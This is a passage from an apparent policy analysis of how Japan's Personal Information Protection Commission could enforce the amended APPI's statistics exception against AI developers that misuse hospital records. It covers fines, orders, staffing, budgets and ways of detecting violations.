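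The break-even points below are for the hypothetical AI developer, which has receipts of ¥300 million and a profit of ¥180 million. The 50% increase for repeat offenders is an illustrative assumption.

| Fine | Chance of paying it at which the violation stops being profitable |
|---|---|
| ¥180 million (profit only) | 100% |
| ¥300 million (all receipts) | 60% |
| ¥450 million (repeat offender, assumed increase) | 40% |
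| ¥3.4 billion (GDPR ceiling) | About 5% |

The choice between receipts and profit in the Cabinet Order therefore determines whether the fine can deter such a developer when detection is uncertain.

Even a fine on all receipts would deter some sellers more than others. An advertising reseller that keeps ¥10 of every ¥100 it takes would lose money on average if its chance of being fined exceeded one in ten. Someone who sells a stolen list has almost no costs, so the fine would have to be almost certain to outweigh the profit. The fine therefore deters the list trade least, although the Diet most wanted firm action there.

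Publicity may do more than the fine itself to restrain established companies. If the developer had a 10% chance of being caught, the violation would become unprofitable only if exposure cost it more than ¥1.5 billion in lost contracts and other damage, on top of the fine. Losses that large are plausible for a developer that depends on the trust of dozens of hospitals, and its managers may also fear prosecution. A list seller that can close and reopen under another name has no such reputation to protect.

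Whether the reduction for self-reporting works also depends on the chance of detection, because even a generous reduction will not persuade companies to come forward if they are confident they will not be caught. If it halved the developer's ¥300 million fine, the developer would pay a certain ¥150 million by reporting itself, but an average of ¥30 million by staying silent with a 10% chance of detection. On money alone, it would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 50%, for example because an employee had threatened to tell the Commission.

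Most companies don't weigh every violation as coldly as this calculation assumes. Many obey the law because it is the law, and any penalty gives a compliance officer a stronger argument against a tempting project. The new scheme is also clearly better than the old one, under which a company that stopped in time could keep its gains even if the Commission was certain to catch it.

But the government relies on the fines to replace a patient's refusal, and the companies that do make the calculation matter most for that purpose. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely the Commission is to catch a recipient that misuses data inside its own systems. The hypothetical developer would break even only if the Commission caught and fined six out of ten companies that did the same. The Commission would also have to prove serious harm and a lack of care in each case.

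## Whether the Commission can enforce the rules

Nobody knows what share of violations the Commission catches, or how far that share is from six in ten. Its staffing and past use of its powers give some idea, and they worry people who otherwise accept the amendment. Uga, the clearest example, understands why developers need the statistics exception, but he told BUSINESS LAWYERS that people abroad describe Japanese laws as having no teeth, and that the APPI was no exception.

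The exception relies on later checks instead of letting patients refuse, so its supporters have as much reason as its critics to want a strong Commission. Hospitals could stop sharing data altogether after one large scandal.

### From guidance to orders

The Commission can demand a report from a company or inspect its premises. If it finds a problem, it usually begins with guidance or advice under Article 147, which carries no penalty. It can then make a formal recommendation under Article 148, and after that issue an order. Disobeying an order is a crime, and 渡邉 notes that the amendment raises the penalty for it.

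Uga thinks the old conditions for orders were far too strict. The amendment relaxes them and widens what an order can contain:

| | Current Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | The company has ignored a recommendation without good reason, and serious harm to people's rights is imminent | The company has ignored a recommendation, and serious harm may occur |
| Emergency order, with no recommendation first | Serious harm is already happening | Serious harm is imminent |
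| What the company must do | Stop and correct the violation | Also notify people, publish the facts or take other steps to protect them |

Suppose a developer has started matching hospital records with its own customer list but has not yet contacted anyone. The Commission would struggle to show that serious harm was imminent, as the current test requires. The new test would allow it to order the developer to stop once the developer had ignored a recommendation.

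The wider range of what orders can require matters just as much to patients. 渡邉 expects that an order could specify whom a company must tell, what it must tell them, and when. Many patients would first learn of the project from such a message. If the developer held only coded records, the hospital would have to pass the message on.

Uga would drop the recommendation stage and argues that the Commission would lose no flexibility, because it could still settle minor cases through guidance. Keeping the stage would give a company a chance to answer before it faces a criminal penalty. That seems reasonable in a dispute over whether a model counts as statistics. The stage is harder to defend when a company is selling diagnoses, although the Commission may then be able to use an emergency order.

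Companies may fear being named publicly even before the Commission issues an order. The Act expressly provides for naming a company only when it disobeys an order. But 渡邉 and 越田 (2026) point out in *個人情報保護委員会「令和７年度年次報告」のご報告*, their summary of the Commission's annual report, that the Commission often names companies that receive a recommendation, and sometimes those that receive only guidance. It did so in fiscal 2025 when, for example, a widely used service was likely to harm people or a company had deliberately kept breaking the law.

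### The Commission's record in fiscal 2025

渡邉 and 越田 give these figures for the Commission's supervision of businesses. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March.

| Action | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak reports processed | 19,056 | 17,139 |
| Formal demands for a report | 148 | 19 |
| On-site inspections | 47 | 148 |
| Guidance and advice | 395 | 455 |
| Recommendations | 1 | 2 |
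| Orders | 0 | 1 |

The rise in inspections came mainly from ministries using powers the Commission had delegated to them, so the figure overstates what the Commission's own staff did. Other counts of guidance differ. MLex's *Japan privacy regulator highlights law review, fewer breach notifications* (2026) gives 506 measures for the public and private sectors together, and Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* gives 649. All three sources report two recommendations and one order.

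On 16 May 2025 the Commission issued an emergency order and a recommendation to the name-list broker Business Planning (ビジネスプランニング). It was the only emergency order that Uga counted in the Act's first twenty years or so. The broker had supplied people's details knowing that the buyer might use them illegally, which exposed those people to fraud gangs. It had also failed to keep the required records of its sales. In September the Commission made a recommendation to another broker, Chuo Business Service (中央ビジネスサービス), which had also known that its data might reach fraudsters.

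About 94% of the leak reports involved 1,000 people or fewer, and roughly 9,000 involved an organisation handing or sending something to the wrong person. A pharmacy that gives a customer someone else's prescription needs better checks at the counter, and guidance from the Commission is probably enough. The figures therefore do not show that the Commission ignored thousands of serious violations, and the brokers' cases show that it will act against a business that knowingly supplies criminals.

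Still, the small accidents take up staff time. The Commission's annual report, *令和７年度年次報告*, lists 237 authorised posts in its secretariat on 31 March 2026, close to Uga's figure of about 240. Businesses and public bodies together reported 19,417 leaks that year, or about 82 for each post. The same staff also supervise government agencies, local authorities and the national identity number system, negotiate with foreign regulators and draft the new rules. The hacking reports that 日本時事新聞 counted for early October 2026 added to this work.

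The Commission also has not had to investigate many cases like a breach of the exception. Victims of a name-list broker get telephone calls from criminals, and the police may find the list, but a developer that tests a new product on hospital records may leave no trace outside its own computers.

### Requests to hosting and search companies

An order is of little use if the Commission can't find the company, or if the company ignores it and leaves people's details online. Article 148-2 will let the Commission ask search providers, businesses that supply the violator with servers or cloud storage, and others to help stop the violation.

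If an anonymous website published the names and diagnoses of 5,000 patients, the Commission could ask the hosting company to take the site down and a search company to remove it from results. It might also ask a platform that distributes AI models to withdraw one that reproduces patients' letters. These requests would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, so acting quickly would be very important.

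The companies do not have to comply with a request. Uga welcomed the new provision but would have allowed orders to hosts too, because a host can support a serious violation without committing one itself. A reasonable objection is that a host may know nothing about the dispute and could have to cut off a customer who turns out to be innocent. 渡邉 thinks a request will carry considerable weight in practice. That is likely for a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but much less likely for a small foreign host that attracts customers by ignoring complaints. A site publishing stolen records would have good reason to choose such a host.

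### Lawsuits by consumer groups

The Commission also considered letting approved consumer groups sue companies, either for an injunction to stop a violation or for damages. In a damages suit, a group could establish that a company owed compensation to many people, who could then claim their shares without each having to prove liability.

Such suits could matter because few patients would sue alone. If a court awarded ¥3,000 to each of the 200,000 patients in the earlier advertising example, the developer would owe ¥600 million, twice its largest likely administrative fine. The court would first have to accept that distress deserved compensation, but even the possibility of such an award could help deter the developer.

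Business groups feared a flood of unjustified suits, and the government left the idea out of the bill. Uga regrets this and thinks the fear is groundless. He cites several Japanese laws that raised similar worries:

- People have brought fewer than 20 suits a year on average under the law on access to government information.
- Approved consumer groups bring about five injunction suits a year under consumer law.
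- They bring about one suit a year to establish a company's liability to a group of consumers.
- The 2015 privacy reform made it clear that people could go to court to enforce their requests about their own data, and no flood of suits has followed in nearly ten years.

The figures are good evidence against the business groups' fear, but they give less support to Uga's other argument, that private suits could make up for the Commission's shortage of staff. If consumer groups sue over liability only once a year across the whole economy, they would probably bring few privacy cases. Uga notes that people now see how rarely these suits are used as the problem. The groups would need money and technical help as well as a right to sue.

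The government gave the Diet a more technical reason for waiting. According to 渡邉, it said it was still working out how such suits would fit with the existing system for consumer groups. This is difficult because the present damages procedure concerns consumer contracts, and a patient has no contract with an AI developer that receives records from a hospital. But the Diet could have solved the problem by writing a separate procedure into the APPI. It would have been easier to start with injunction suits, since the court would not have to put a monetary value on anyone's distress.

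Both committees asked the government to keep studying the two kinds of suit and to listen to consumers and businesses. The resolutions reprinted by 渡邉 differ by one word. The House of Representatives committee referred to harm from "unlawful" handling of personal information, while the House of Councillors committee left out "unlawful". The omission might matter because it would leave room to study compensation even where a company had obeyed the law, although neither resolution commits the government to introducing anything.

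### Companies without assets in Japan

Members of the Diet asked how the Commission would collect a fine from a foreign company that broke the exception's limits. The government answered that it would serve the payment order through Japan's consulates and seize the company's assets in Japan if it did not pay. The government admitted that enforcement would be difficult if the company had no assets there.

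A large AI company with an office in Tokyo and thousands of paying Japanese customers has a business in Japan to lose, and it will usually have assets there that can be seized. The rules are hardest to enforce against a small foreign developer that receives hospital records but sells its products and keeps its money outside Japan.

In that case the Commission might still be able to fine the Japanese hospital. This gives hospitals a good reason to prefer developers with assets in Japan, or to ask foreign ones for a financial guarantee. But the easiest party to punish may then be the one that was deceived. When a foreign developer scrapes the data from the web, no hospital is involved, and the Commission can pursue only the developer.

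The Commission's best-known action against a foreign AI company, its 2023 warning to OpenAI, used its weakest enforcement power. The warning was guidance under Article 147, so ignoring it would not in itself have been a crime. Guidance may work well with a company that wants to stay in the Japanese market, but it would probably do little to stop one that had already decided to break the rules.

The government also pointed to cooperation with foreign authorities, and 渡邉 and 越田 count 79 meetings between the Commission and foreign bodies in fiscal 2025. A foreign regulator can investigate under its own law and might impose its own penalty, which could stop the misuse but would not collect Japan's fine. The Commission has more influence over a developer before the records leave Japan than after, so the House of Councillors committee's request that monitoring include foreign companies is useful.

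### More staff and money

Both committees expected the amendment to create more work for the Commission and asked the government to expand the Commission's staff and budget. Later, on 13 November 2026, Communist members of the Diet responded to a surge in large leaks by asking the government and the Commission to redesign privacy policy to deal with AI-driven attacks, as しんぶん赤旗 reported in *情報流出から国民守れ* (2026). If the Commission moves its investigators to those leaks, fewer will be free to check how companies use the exception.

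The visible budget response so far is modest. The Commission's spending review, *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026), lists ¥253.6 million for its data use and supervision programme in fiscal 2026 and a request for ¥305.6 million in fiscal 2027, about a fifth more. The programme is a small part of the Commission's spending; its whole budget for fiscal 2025 was about ¥4.07 billion. The programme pays mostly for research and outside contractors and has no line for salaries, so the request cannot be used to work out how many investigators the Commission will gain.

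A request is also some way from a budget. In each of the four years from 2023 to 2026, the programme's initial budget was smaller than the Commission had asked for. And the Commission did not spend all that it got:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Initial budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ¥348 million | ¥252 million | ¥184 million |
| 2024 | ¥279 million | ¥239 million | ¥99 million |
| 2025 | ¥266 million | ¥260 million | ¥167 million |
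| 2026 | ¥284 million | ¥254 million | Year not finished |

The low spending suggests that money for contractors has not been the main limit on this programme. This fits Uga's view that the Commission is short of staff, though competitive bidding may also have kept costs down.

The targets in the review are more worrying than the sums, because none measures how well the Commission finds violations by companies. They cover training for industry privacy bodies and inspections of government agencies and local authorities. Outside reviewers also questioned why reported leaks in the public sector kept rising, from 1,159 in fiscal 2023 to 2,278 in fiscal 2025, while more public bodies adopted complete security rules. They asked the Commission to analyse whether the two were connected. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but the Commission will also face the question of whether written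 rules prevent misuse under the exception, because a developer can have excellent rules and still misuse the data.

### The planned penalties in Japan's AI law

Japan has a separate AI law, which the Diet enacted in May 2025 mainly to promote the use of AI. The law lets the government investigate AI companies and give them guidance, but gives it little power to compel them. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and add penalties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

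The outline would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press thinks the government has OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. If the measures made it harder for criminals to use these services to break into hospitals' computer systems, they could reduce leaks of the records that hospitals and developers hold.

According to Jiji, the new duty concerns attacks rather than the use of personal data. A developer that received patients' records for a statistical model and then used them for advertising would still answer to the Commission under the APPI. So would a small company that builds a diagnostic tool and provides no advanced AI service to the public. The bill would not create an administrative fine for a hospital or online shop with poor security, which is the gap that critics of the privacy amendment most wanted to close.

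The bill could help indirectly if officials investigating a large AI company found misused records and told the Commission. The Diet would have to make sure the two authorities could share their findings. Otherwise the same company might face two investigations, neither of which examined all of its training data.

### How a breach would come to light

The Commission is most likely to learn of breaches that people outside the company can see. If a developer sells patients' details, the buyers know, and some of the patients will notice the calls or advertisements that follow. The Commission's telephone line already receives many complaints of this general kind. In fiscal 2025, it received 8,073 complaints about businesses, and the most common subjects were the purposes for which companies used data and whether they shared it with others.

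One complaint will rarely lead the Commission to an AI developer. A patient who sees an advertisement for diabetic food could suspect a pharmacy, a supermarket or a search engine, and has no reason to think of a developer. But if fifty patients of the same clinics complained about the same advertiser, the Commission could compare their complaints with the published notices and find the developer they had in common. This would work only if its staff recorded complaints in enough detail to connect them.

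Hidden reuse is much harder to discover. Inspections could find some of it, but how much depends on which companies the Commission inspects. Suppose 2,000 companies receive records under the exception and the Commission inspects 100 at random each year. Each company has a 5% chance of inspection in any year and about a 23% chance over five years. If 200 of the companies hold medical records and the Commission inspects only those, their yearly chance rises to 50%. This invented example shows how much the House of Councillors committee's request for priority supervision of sensitive information could achieve without new staff.

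Inspectors also need to understand how AI companies store and reuse data. A developer could show them a properly trained diabetes model without mentioning that the product team had copied the records, and they would need that knowledge to find the copy. To learn more about this, the Commission paid Deloitte Tohmatsu ¥14.3 million in fiscal 2025 to study AI development that uses personal information.

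An employee of the developer is probably the best source of information about a breach. An engineer who sees hospital records in the wrong training set knows what the data is and that it should not be there. The Commission already handles disclosures under Japan's whistleblower protection law. It could encourage them by telling developers' staff how to report, and by requiring the published notices to state the permitted use clearly enough for an engineer to recognise a breach.

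Some violations of the rules will come to light by accident, through reports of data leaks. Companies normally have to report a leak of sensitive information to the Commission, and such leaks made up 10,603 of the 17,139 reports from businesses in fiscal 2025. If a hacker stole hospital records from a developer two years after it had finished its project, the Commission might learn from the report that the developer had never deleted them. The Commission could check for this routinely by comparing each developer's leak reports with its notices, but it would find the violation only after the records had been stolen.

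Hospitals could catch some misuse through audits, but they may hesitate to report violations if their own checks were poor. The Commission could encourage reports by stating in its guidelines that it will treat prompt disclosure as evidence of care.

The simplest improvement would be to have developers keep better evidence of how they use the data. According to its October paper, the Commission plans to require systems that prevent use for other purposes. It could specify that these systems include a log of every copy of the records and every model trained on them. An inspector with only a day at the developer's office could compare the log with the published notice and ask about any mismatch. A dishonest company could falsify the log, but it would need several employees to keep quiet about it.
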